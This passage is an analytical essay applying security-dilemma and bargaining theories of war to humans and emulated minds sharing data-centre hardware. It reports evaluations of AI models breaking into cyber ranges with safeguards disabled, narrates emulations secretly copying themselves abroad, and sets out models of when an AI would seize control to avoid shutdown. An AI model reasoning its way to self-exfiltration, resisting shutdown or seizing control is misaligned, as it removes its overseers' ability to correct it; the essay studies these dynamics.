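Where the dispute falls among Jervis's worlds also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and in computer networks the evidence from 2026 shifted towards attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April Anthropic's model became the first to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported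 that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that a misconfigured router let them start further inside than intended, and that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre added that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but AISI thought that bigger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results. AI also helps defenders, and AISI staff used frontier models to find and fix real weaknesses in the institute's own research platform.

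These results concern AI systems, but they bear on emulations because either side could use such tools. An emulated novelist with access to such a model, and a way round its safeguards, would be a much more serious intruder than the novelist alone. The median cost of a successful run by the newer OpenAI model was $168, according to Help Net Security. Jervis's question about money also depends on what it would cost to defend a network against such an attack with a full security team, which nobody can yet say. Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative view that owners can secure their computers looks weaker after this year's results, though the tests have not refuted it.

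An attacker who breaks into hardware must also hold it. An emulation that took over a data centre's software would still not control the circuit breakers, whereas police who entered the building would be much harder to dislodge. In the early years, attack would therefore have the advantage against emulations, which could not defend the place where they lived, while humans could often recover what they lost. Jervis's table assumes the same balance between attack and defence for both sides, but here the balance would differ. Emulations would be near the doubly dangerous corner, and humans would be closer to the world in which a dilemma exists but restraint is not too risky. A power station with its own guards would make the two sides' positions more alike, which gives emulations another reason to want one and humans another reason to object.

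### A spiral, move by move

Suppose that ten emulations run in one data centre, and that nobody involved, human or emulation, wants anything except to be safe.

In January a software fault starts an extra copy of one emulation, which runs unnoticed for a weekend. The operator then installs a remote off-switch and gives a government emergency office access to it. The humans see the switch as a safety device, like a sprinkler system, and assume the emulations do too. The emulations have no evidence that anyone means them harm, but a stranger can now stop all ten of them in seconds. Previously, a shutdown would have involved staff who knew them.

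In March the emulations spend their earnings on batteries and a generator that would keep them running for an hour after a power cut, because a few minutes of battery power might not give them time to save their states. They consider the purchase modest, but the humans ask why anyone who didn't expect a shutdown would spend so much to survive one. The humans know they would never use the switch without good reason, so they begin to wonder whether the emulations are planning something that would justify using it.

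In May the government bans private generators for emulations and stops sales of new chips to them, including replacements, until it completes a review. Officials reason that peaceful emulations can easily wait a few months. The emulations see that their chips are wearing out and that nobody has set a date for the review to end. They reason that if the government wanted only an emergency brake, it already had one in January and didn't need these measures. Some now suspect for the first time that the government wants them gone.

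In July the emulations send copies of themselves to storage companies in two other countries and tell nobody, because humans could delete any copy they knew about. A network engineer notices petabytes of unexplained traffic. The emulations see the copies as their only remaining safeguard, but the officials see minds that deny any hostile purpose secretly moving to where humans can't shut them down.

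In September the government installs a second switch and draws up a plan to take over the building, and the emulations find out. Both sides have now spent money and are less safe than they were in January, although nobody has attacked anyone. The operator could have settled the matter cheaply in March by supplying the hour of backup power itself.

In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, made the same mistake as the humans when he told a Senate committee that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a spiral of hostility sustains itself. A government that is sure of its own peaceful intentions assumes that others are sure of them too, so it takes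 any objection as proof of guilt.

The political scientist Charles Glaser finds a gap in this account in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). He points out that rational parties should not assume the worst merely because they are uncertain. If peaceful and hostile emulations would both have bought the generator, the humans learn nothing from the purchase about which kind they face, and should not become more suspicious. Glaser cites Andrew Kydd's game-theoretic answer, which requires only that the humans see some chance that the emulations feel safe. Peaceful emulations that felt safe might not have bought a generator, so the purchase is some evidence of hostility.

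Such beliefs can build quickly. Suppose the humans initially see a 10% chance that the emulations are hostile. They think hostile emulations would certainly buy the generator, while peaceful ones would buy it only half the time, because otherwise they would feel safe without it. After the purchase, the humans should put the chance of hostility at 18%. Three more steps with the same odds would raise it to 31%, then 47%, then 64%. Each update is reasonable given the humans' belief about how safe the emulations feel, but that belief is wrong throughout. The emulations could make the same mistake about the humans.

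### Doubts about the theory

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera defends offence–defence theory, which he sums up as the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy. He says it explains several causes of war, including opportunistic expansion and the advantage of striking first. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* reports that critics doubt the underlying idea is usable at all.

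Offensive realists object that nobody can measure the balance, because most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, and wars also depend on numbers, skill and luck. Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered in a 1998 article, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces, and argued that military analysts already make roughly this kind of comparison. A similar ratio would make sense for hardware, dividing what an intruder must spend to take control of a data centre by what its owner must spend to keep it. But most of these costs are unknown, and those that are known, such as the $168, change within months, so a government could easily get the balance wrong, as Europe's governments did in 1914.

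Glaser also cites work by James Fearon arguing that the frequency of war over broad historical periods runs against the theory's predictions. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, suggests that, contrary to the usual view, the worst outcome comes when attack has a middling advantage. When the advantage is large, war is likely but tends to be small and quick and to do little damage. When it is middling, states spend heavily on arms to deter one another, and the wars that still happen are longer and more destructive. If the argument carried over to hardware, the most dangerous period would be one in which humans could seize many of the sites where emulations run but not all of them, so that both sides armed heavily and a fight dragged on across the power grid. But a quick war could be much worse for emulations than for states, because a state usually survives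 a lost campaign, while an emulation does not survive the loss of its last copy.

Alexander Wendt objects that fear of this sort is learned. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that states become enemies or friends through how they treat one another, and that the lack of an authority above them does not by itself make them enemies. If aliens made contact, he suggested, humans would be alert, but whether they prepared to fight would depend on how they interpreted the aliens' first gestures. Emulations would be much less strange to humans, since they would start with human memories and, in some cases, living relatives.

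Glaser replies that Wendt uses "security dilemma" to mean a result of how states deal with one another, whereas Jervis uses it to mean a situation that geography and technology create before those dealings begin. Both ideas apply to hardware. The off-switch would exist however friendly everyone was, and emulations would depend on nobody using it, but friendliness would affect how much they minded. Jervis says the dilemma weakens when two sides share a culture or have compatible values, because losing to the other side is then less terrible. An emulation whose daughter worked in the emergency office would probably worry less about the remote switch than one made by pooling data from many brains.

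In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?* (1996), Randall Schweller argued that if all states wanted only safety, they would have little to fight about, and that the neighbours of a greedy state face a real threat instead of a dilemma. Glaser disagrees. He defines a greedy state as one with motives for expansion beyond security, and such a state may also be afraid, so a buildup meant to deter it may give it another reason to expand. He also observes that a state that wants only safety may come to see expansion as useful once it faces a greedy rival.

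Schweller's argument fits two governments better than it fits a population. Suppose one emulation in twenty wanted power and the rest wanted to be left alone. If humans could not tell them apart, they would treat all twenty as suspects. The other nineteen would then be in the situation Jervis describes and would have reason to buy generators.

### The Cold War as a test

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union is the obvious test of the spiral model. Jervis (2001) re-examined it in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* after some of the Soviet archives had opened. He reasoned that if the model were right, both governments would have been preoccupied with defence, regretted the conflict and welcomed a stable settlement, but fear of being exploited would have kept them from reaching one. He needed the archives because a hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear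 of loss, and behaviour alone seldom shows which.

Parts of the Cold War record fit the security dilemma. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate after an American nuclear attack, and Jervis finds that from then on both governments kept building weapons mostly out of fear of inferiority. In Europe the Soviet army was larger than it needed to be and arranged for attack, so Western governments had to assume the worst, though researchers have yet to find serious plans for unprovoked aggression against the West in the archives. The United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more ways of using them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. The outline of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate was visible by the early 1950s, but they took almost a quarter of a century to formalise it.

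The origins of the Cold War do not fit the security dilemma. Stalin saw rivals as mortal threats and needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so Jervis doubts that any reasonable American gesture would have reassured him. His successors believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so they could not sincerely accept the status quo. American leaders would gladly have accepted it, but they thought this was impossible and tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. The effects of this defensive policy were hard to distinguish from those of expansion. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, events beyond their control or their own ideas of what safety requires prevent the bargain. He concludes that the root of the Cold War was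 at best a clash of social systems, and that it ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped seeing world politics as class struggle.

The spiral model explains much of the arms race but little of the quarrel behind it. Better information and a few concessions could stop a spiral over hardware like the one that began with the January switch. A deep dilemma would be harder to escape, and falling computing costs could produce one. The superpowers might have settled with each other, but they kept facing revolutions that neither had started. Humans and emulations might likewise agree on a fair division of today's chips, then find ten years later that new chips could run ten times as many minds for the same money. The agreement would no longer give either side the protection it had bargained for, even though neither had broken it.

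Cold War crises went better than one would expect from the model because fear made leaders on both sides careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, probably without needing to, and Khrushchev settled for less than he could have got. Jervis attributes this to the overwhelming consequences both men faced if they failed to agree. A government that could cut the power to a single building running emulations would not face consequences on that scale.

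## When striking first would pay

Fear of nuclear war made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful, but when a fight would do less damage, fear can give each side a reason to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into a war because each worries about the other's fears.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would be happy to let him. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Business partners face the same problem if each feels slightly tempted to run off with the firm's money and suspects the other of planning to. Emulations and the operators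 of their data centre could face it too. The operators might cut the power because they expect the emulations to lock them out, and the emulations might lock them out because they expect the operators to cut the power.

Schelling first tried to give every link in the chain of "he thinks I think" its own probability, but nothing connected one link to the next, so each probability was a fresh guess. He instead gave each side a single probability, known to both, of attacking when it has no good reason to, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden wish to conquer. He set the payoffs at 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a war that both sides start, and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack.

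Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking without good reason. If the other side otherwise chooses peace, peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If the chance is 80% on each side, peace is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Below 50%, fear adds nothing to the danger, because each side can work out that the other has no reason to strike first. Above 50%, war is certain. Schelling had set out to test the intuition that two sides' fears feed on each other and gradually raise the danger, but in this model they don't. If either side's chance is above 50%, there will be a war even if the other side's is zero.

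### A game of seizing hardware

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Suppose humans and emulations must each decide whether to seize the hardware or refrain, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative and the same for both sides.

| | The other side refrains | The other side seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 1 | 0 |
| **Seize** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both sides do best under peace, because emulations keep earning and humans keep benefiting from their work. A side that seizes the hardware unopposed gets 0.8, since it is safe but has lost the other's cooperation. If both try at once, they fight over damaged machines and each gets 0.3 on average. A side that holds back while the other seizes the hardware gets nothing. These payoffs leave out later retaliation, which would make seizing less attractive.

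Let p be the probability one side assigns to the other seizing. Refraining is worth 1 − p, because it yields 1 if the other side refrains and 0 otherwise. Seizing is worth 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.8 − 0.5p. Seizing is better when 0.8 − 0.5p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 0.4.

Schelling gives a general version of this rule in a footnote. A side should compare its loss from seizing needlessly, here 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, with its loss from holding back when the other side seizes, here 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. It should seize once the odds that the other side will seize exceed the ratio of the first loss to the second. Here that ratio is 2 to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.4.

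A side that had no idea whether the other would seize the hardware, and so put the chance at a half, would seize it, even though it would prefer peace to anything it could win. Both sides refrain if they expect restraint and seize if they expect seizure, and in either case neither could do better by changing its choice alone.

The threshold depends heavily on how badly the loser fares. If emulations knew that humans would only pause them and restart them later, losing might be worth 0.2 to them instead of nothing. They would then lose 0.1 by mistakenly refraining, and would not seize unless they thought the chance of a human seizure was above two-thirds. If losing were worth more than 0.3, fear alone would never give them a reason to seize.

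Humans would probably start with a higher threshold for seizing the hardware than emulations, because they could more easily recover from losing. But the difference would protect neither side. Suppose humans would seize the hardware only if they thought the chance of the emulations doing so was above two-thirds, while the emulations would act if they thought the chance of a human seizure was above 40%. If the emulations came to put that chance at 50%, they would act. Humans who could follow this reasoning would then expect a seizure and seize the hardware too.

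Each side therefore has an interest in making the other feel safe. Schelling compares the situation to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since they can't do business until he has it. A data-centre operator who paid for the emulations' backup power would be following the same principle.

The danger also grows with how long each side has to trust the other. Schelling let the two sides take turns and found the same all-or-nothing result, except that the chances of an unreasonable attack add up over all future turns. In the hardware game, suppose humans can seize at the start of any month, and each month there is a 5% chance that a reckless emulation will seize the hardware whatever the others want. Seizing now is worth 0.8 to the humans. If they expect to share the hardware for four more months,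 waiting is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so they wait. If they expect to share it for five months, waiting is worth about 0.77, so they seize in the first month. The game is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only the final outcome, and humans who also valued each month of the emulations' work would wait longer.

### How fear can build up

People facing a burglar seldom calculate. Schelling also considered a householder whose finger tightens on the trigger as he gets more frightened. The burglar sees this and gets more nervous, which frightens the householder further. In this version, small fears do grow into large ones, because neither man is choosing a strategy. Groups can behave the same way even if every member is rational. When a committee votes on whether to attack, its members have different thresholds and some may be absent, so the chance of a majority for attack rises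 with the danger they perceive. A cabinet deciding whether to shut down a data centre would be such a group, and so would ten emulations deciding whether to lock the centre's doors.

An imperfect alarm can have the same effect on a single calculating party. Schelling's example is a radar system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull. Unless its owner buys a better system, he can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. If he becomes more afraid of an attack, he will act on weaker evidence and be more likely to launch his bombers because of a seagull. His rival then has more to fear and makes the same adjustment.

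Both sides in a dispute over hardware might use such alarms. Emulations might have a program that locks the operators out if engineers arrive unexpectedly at night, and the operators might have one that cuts the power if it detects a large unexplained data transfer. Suppose each side would have a 4% chance of seizing the hardware by mistake if it had nothing to fear from the other, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees that the other side will seize. Both chances would then settle at 8%. If they rose by nine-tenths of a point instead, they would settle at 40%, the level at which the sides in the hardware game would start to seize deliberately. If they rose by a full point or more, they would never settle.

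Schelling found that if two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to use identical alarms, they would do best to agree to have none. But such an agreement is hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see the instructions for interpreting signals that make up much of an alarm system. Software would make this especially difficult, since either side could change its program's sensitivity in a second. Schelling thought the sides might do better to spend money on making each other's alarms more accurate, though he warned that some improvements would lead the alarms' owners to accept more false alarms.

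Fear can also build up among parties that calculate perfectly but don't know each other's characters. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys the mathematics. In the paper's model of the "Hobbesian trap", each side knows how averse it is to attacking but not how averse the other is. A few possible opponents would attack whatever happened. The others want only security, but striking first gives an advantage.

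For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a given side will seize the hardware no matter what. Otherwise it prefers peace, but will seize if the chance that the other side will do so is above some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Both sides know this chance is at least 5%, so a side with a threshold below 5% will seize. That raises the chance of a given side seizing to 17%. Sides with thresholds below 17% will then seize too, which raises the chance to 45%. This is above every possible threshold, so both sides are certain to seize, even though there is a 95% chance that a given side would have preferred peace.

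Baliga and Sjöström's result requires that no possible opponent would always refrain from striking first. If 70% of possible opponents in the example would never seize hardware, the cascade would stop at about 13%. How far the cascade went would therefore depend on how many of the people chosen for emulation, and of the officials with access to the off-switch, would accept defeat rather than strike first. Many people would probably refuse to kill on suspicion, but fewer might refuse to lock a door or press a pause button.

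### Comparison with the prisoner's dilemma

In the hardware game, both sides can avoid conflict because each prefers peace if it can trust the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under present law, humans and advanced AI systems will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma instead. In that game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

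In Salib and Goldstein's basic model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Dividing by 3,000 gives 1 for peace, 0.33 for mutual attack, 0 for the victim and 1.67 for the attacker. The first three numbers almost match the hardware game, but there an unopposed attack is worth somewhat less than peace. This difference determines whether reassurance can work, because if an unopposed attack is worth 1.67, a side gains by attacking even when it is completely sure of the other's restraint.

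Salib and Goldstein treat attack as so valuable because the law makes an AI system its owner's property. A company wants all the value its system can produce, and a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to switch off or retrain the first system. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist, and its resistance would bring governments in on the company's side. The argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability, because humans can reliably control weaker systems and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from humans.

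Early emulations would have less to gain from an unopposed seizure than the AI in this model, and peace would probably be worth more to them. They would win machines that still needed human engineers, electricity and a steady supply of replacement chips. They would also lose their jobs and, if they were copied from particular people, their standing with former friends and families. An emulation that remembered being human would presumably care about these things, whereas Salib and Goldstein's AI cares about humans only as far as they help or hinder its goals.

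The humans' position is less clear because they would want different things. A company that owned emulations outright would have the incentives that Salib and Goldstein describe. It could replace an independent-minded emulation with copies of a more devoted one, or use the hardware for other work. If AI systems could do the emulation's work for much less, the company would also save money by switching it off. The emulated person's widow would not share these incentives, nor would a court that regarded deletion as homicide.

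Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but the company controls the off-switch, so its payoffs would matter most. If the company had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and so would gain by seizing the hardware whatever the emulations did, the emulations would expect it to seize, and peace would fail even if they preferred it. The hardware game, in which peace is possible, therefore fits emulations better than the prisoner's dilemma only where the people who control the off-switch value emulations for more than their labour, or would lose heavily by shutting them down. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property, so that trade makes peace worth more than victory.

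Economists have named this kind of trap after Hobbes. He thought most people would prefer peace if they could be sure of their neighbours, but that they had to suspect everybody, "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", because they couldn't tell the two apart. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

### A model of the fear of shutdown

In the hardware game, a side seizes because of what it expects the other to do at one moment. An emulation might also worry about the risk, accumulated over years, that humans will switch it off. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when such a risk would lead an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to take control. The same arithmetic applies to anything that values its future and that humans can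 switch off.

The machine receives a reward of 1 for each time step in which it is running, and at each step there is a fixed chance that humans will shut it down for good. Later rewards count for less, by an amount set by a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward in the next step is worth 99% of the same reward now, and a reward in the step after that about 98%. The machine can instead take control at the start. It then forgoes the first step's reward and may suffer a further loss, but nobody can ever shut it down.

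Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 0.01 per step. If the machine stays under human control, each step is worth 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, times as much as the one before, because the machine discounts later rewards and may be shut down before it receives them. The sum of these rewards is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. If the machine takes control with no further loss, the sum is 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 99. It would therefore be willing to give up as much as 48.75 in reward, nearly half the value of a secure future, to remove the risk of shutdown.

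Less patient machines would accept a much smaller loss to take control. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown at each step, the most they would accept is about 3.7 steps' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, taking control isn't worthwhile even if it involves no loss and the risk of shutdown is 50%. The model doesn't specify how long a step is, which matters a great deal when applying it to a person. A 1% risk every day would make a shutdown within a year almost certain, while a 1% risk every year would leave a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown for a decade.

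Saklakov's paper is a single-author preprint, and readers should check its attributions before repeating them. One footnote credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with a theorem that another footnote correctly credits to Alexander Turner and colleagues. The paper also gets the title of Salib and Goldstein's article wrong and cites it for a claim about many competing actors, though the article's game has two players. The sums above are correct. The theorem shows that most randomly drawn goals give a machine a reason to avoid being shut down. It is less relevant to emulations than to AI, because an emulation's goals would come from a person, who might accept some risk of death for the sake of other things.

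Saklakov assumes that attempts to take control always succeed, that the machine is then safe forever, that its life is as good as before, and that every shutdown is permanent. Each assumption makes seizing control look better than it would be for an early emulation. The calculations below use his formulas but are not in his paper. They keep the same discount factor and 1% risk, change one assumption at a time, and treat a failed attempt as worth nothing.

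| Change to the model | Value of staying | Value of a successful seizure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except that seizure can fail | 50.25 | 99 | 51% |
| Humans soon reverse nine shutdowns in ten | 91 | 99 | 92% |
| After a seizure, humans have a 0.5% chance per step of retaking the hardware | 50.25 | 66 | 76% |
| Life after a seizure is worth half as much per step | 50.25 | 49.5 | No chance is high enough |

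An emulation gains from seizing hardware only if its chance of success exceeds the value of staying put divided by the value of a successful seizure. If humans soon reverse nine shutdowns in ten, and a brief pause does the emulation no harm, the risk of permanent shutdown falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the emulation would need to be 92% sure of success. Few people planning to break into a guarded data centre and hold it against the police could justify that much confidence. The last row matters most for emulations that depend on human engineers, wages and company. If seizure would destroy half of what makes their lives worth living, they should stay put even if it had no other drawback and was certain to work.

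A conscience has a similar effect. Saklakov models an AI with human-friendly values as one that would find harming people enormously bad, and he shows that it would never seize control. An emulation with ordinary scruples would fall somewhere between that AI and one indifferent to harming people. At a 1% risk, it would not seize control if harming the operators troubled it as much as losing half its future.

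Saklakov then adds a human player, who chooses between trusting the machine and shutting it down first. He claims that if the machine would lose nothing by taking control, no stable peace is possible. A human would expect such a machine to take control, and so would do better to shut it down. The machine would expect the shutdown and have no reason to hold back, so the two would fight. Peace can last only if the machine would be worse off after taking control, and if humans know this.

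The claim is weaker than it looks, because the machine's calculation includes a 1% risk of shutdown even when the human has decided to trust it. If trust meant that humans would never shut it down, staying would be worth 100 and taking control only 99, since the machine would lose one step's reward by taking control. It would then prefer to stay, even though taking control carried no other penalty and was certain to succeed. Saklakov acknowledges that the machine's incentive would change with what it expected humans to do, but he holds it fixed.

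His argument therefore applies to a human who trusts a machine now but might change his mind. With a discount factor of 0.99, and if a seizure was certain to succeed and caused it no losses, the machine would stay peaceful as long as the risk of shutdown was below about one in ten thousand per step. If one attempt in ten failed, it could tolerate a risk about twelve times higher. Humans could more easily keep the risk below that higher limit, provided that emulations believed them.

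### How often states have struck first

By one count, states have seldom fallen into these traps. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 on a standard list. He found three that began mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack it very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

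Reiter's explanation was partly political, since a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies. One morning in October 1973, the Israeli government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. It decided against a preemptive air strike, in part because it would need American support.

Historians dispute some of Reiter's three cases. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought each power's main motive in 1914 was fear that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow first. But they also note Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations had not proved it was about to attack. If the doubters are right, preemptive wars are even rarer than Reiter thought.

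*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) gives a much larger figure, but for a broader category of wars. Dan Lindley, also a political scientist, used databases that classify states by whether they wanted to change the existing order. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order started it against one that wanted change. He estimates that 29% of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 fit this definition, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on how he classified doubtful cases. The share was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century.

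Lindley's databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he can't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of Lindley's 23 or so wars must have been preventive, unless his rule misclassified the attackers' motives. On average, the attackers in these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation. Attackers who wanted to change the existing order usually had at least twice their victims' power.

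Counts of wars are an imperfect guide to the hardware game. They leave out the crises in which frightened leaders held back, so they can't show how often fear of being attacked leads to an attack. They also cover states, which usually survive losing a war and so have less reason to strike first than emulations housed in a single building would have.

States also often overestimate their chances of winning. In earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut, Lindley found that states that started wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945. Even if every shutdown were permanent, an emulation would need a 51% chance of success for a first strike to be worthwhile, so a one-in-three chance would fall well short.

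The fear of losing political support that restrained Israel in 1973 would also restrain emulations, because they would still need humans to sell them chips and electricity after a seizure. It might restrain humans much less. A government that shut down a building full of emulations would lose little support if most of its voters thought of the emulations as software.

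## How a shift in power could bring on a war

In the hardware game, each side could only seize or refrain, but real opponents can also make each other offers. Emulations that feared a shutdown might promise humans a larger share of their earnings, and humans who feared a lockout might promise emulations a guaranteed power supply. A seizure damages machines and interrupts work, so some such deal should leave both sides better off than a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any explanation of war between rational parties must show why they fail to reach such a deal. He complained that arguments from the security dilemma usually explain why two sides come to fear each other, but not why they can't make a deal.

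### Deals that beat fighting

In the bargaining model of war, two sides both want something with a total value of 1. Here it can stand for everything the hardware provides, including earnings, computing time and, for emulations, the chance to go on living. If the sides fight, the fighting destroys a share d and the winner takes the rest. Humans win with probability p and emulations with probability 1 − p, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to humans and (1 − p)(1 − d) to emulations. This version comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Fearon's differs only in subtracting a fixed cost from each side.

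Humans should accept any share above p(1 − d). Emulations should accept any division that leaves them more than (1 − p)(1 − d), so they will let humans have up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If each side has an even chance of winning and a fight would destroy a fifth of the benefits, humans will take anything above 0.4 and emulations will concede anything below 0.6. Every division between those figures beats fighting for both. (Goldstein misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which would shrink this range to a single point.)

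The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is always as wide as the share that fighting would destroy. A change in the chance of winning moves the range but doesn't change its width. If humans had an 80% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.64 to 0.84, so they could get better terms without fighting. The side that can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the best deal in the range. Parties who dislike gambling with their lives would settle for even less, which makes a deal easier to find.

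A deal can still fail if the sides disagree about who would win a war, or if one side can't be trusted to keep the deal. Trust is especially difficult when power is shifting.

### A falling chance of winning

Powell shows that bargaining can break down if one side is about to become much stronger, even when both sides know everything about each other. The following example shows how, using illustrative numbers and two periods, say this decade and the next.

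The hardware yields benefits worth 1 in each of two periods. If humans try to seize it now, the fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits in both periods, leaving the winner 0.8 in each. Humans would win now with probability 0.8, so trying is worth an expected 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8), or 1.28, to them.

To prevent a seizure, emulations have to offer humans at least 1.28 over the two periods. The most they can give in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. They can promise any amount for the second, but by then they will be stronger and no court will enforce the promise. Humans can therefore count only on what they could get by fighting in the second period, which is 0.8 times their chance of winning then. They will seize the hardware now if that chance will be below 0.35. For example, if it will be 0.5, peace is worth up to 1.4 and humans accept it, but if it will be 0.2, peace is worth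 at most 1.16 and they seize the hardware.

The seizure wastes benefits. When the humans' later chance of winning is 0.2, seizing now gives them 1.28 and emulations 0.32 on average, whereas peace would leave 2 to share. Both sides would be better off if humans got 1.5 and emulations 0.5. But under that split, emulations would have to give up half of the second period's benefits when humans could expect only 0.16 from fighting. Both sides can see in advance that emulations would have no reason to give up that much.

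The humans in this example could have reason to fight even if they didn't expect an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great power over the price of oil. Similarly, a government might be certain that emulations would never hurt anyone and still take their hardware, because it expected them to use their later strength to dictate taxes or the price of computing time. Fearon's argument holds even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly.

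Emulations could follow this reasoning too. Goldstein notes that a rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. Emulations with a one-in-five chance of winning would rarely gain from striking first, but they would have a strong reason to hide how fast they were growing.

Fearon adds that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If humans could bind themselves to fight later rather than accept worse terms, emulations would gain nothing from their new strength, and humans would have no reason to seize the hardware now. Humans could bind themselves with an automatic off-switch, triggered if emulations ever demanded more than an agreed share, but this would make false alarms much more dangerous.

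### What the threshold depends on

The threshold of 0.35 rests on these assumptions:

- Each side acts as a single party, and both know the chance of winning in each period.
- One fight settles control of the hardware for good.
- The shift in power will come whatever the sides agree, and no outside authority can enforce their promises.
- Emulations can hand over all of the first period's benefits.
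- In the second period emulations make a final offer, so humans get no more than fighting would bring.
- The second period matters as much as the first.

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Humans seize now if their later chance of winning will be below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Humans make the final offer in the second period | 0.10 |
| Emulations must keep a fifth of the first period's benefits to stay running | 0.60 |
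| The second period counts half as much as the first | They never seize |
| Fighting destroys two-fifths of the benefits | They never seize |

The most important requirement is that emulations keep enough to live on. A government can survive signing away a decade's revenue, but an emulation can't give up the chips it runs on. The more of the hardware emulations need, the less they can offer humans, and the smaller the decline in human power that would lead humans to start a war.

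The damage from fighting would probably grow over time. In the economy Hanson imagines, where emulations do most of the work, a seizure might destroy much more than two-fifths of the benefits. But early emulations would be few and expensive, and humans could lose them without much economic harm. Humans would therefore be most tempted to seize the hardware early on, when their chance of winning would also be highest.

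Divisions within a side could also lead to war, a danger that is missed if each side is treated as a single party. Powell shows that a faction in power may reject a deal that would suit its country if winning a war would help the faction stay in office. A government facing defeat at the next election might therefore take over the data centres, even if most voters would be better off with a settlement.

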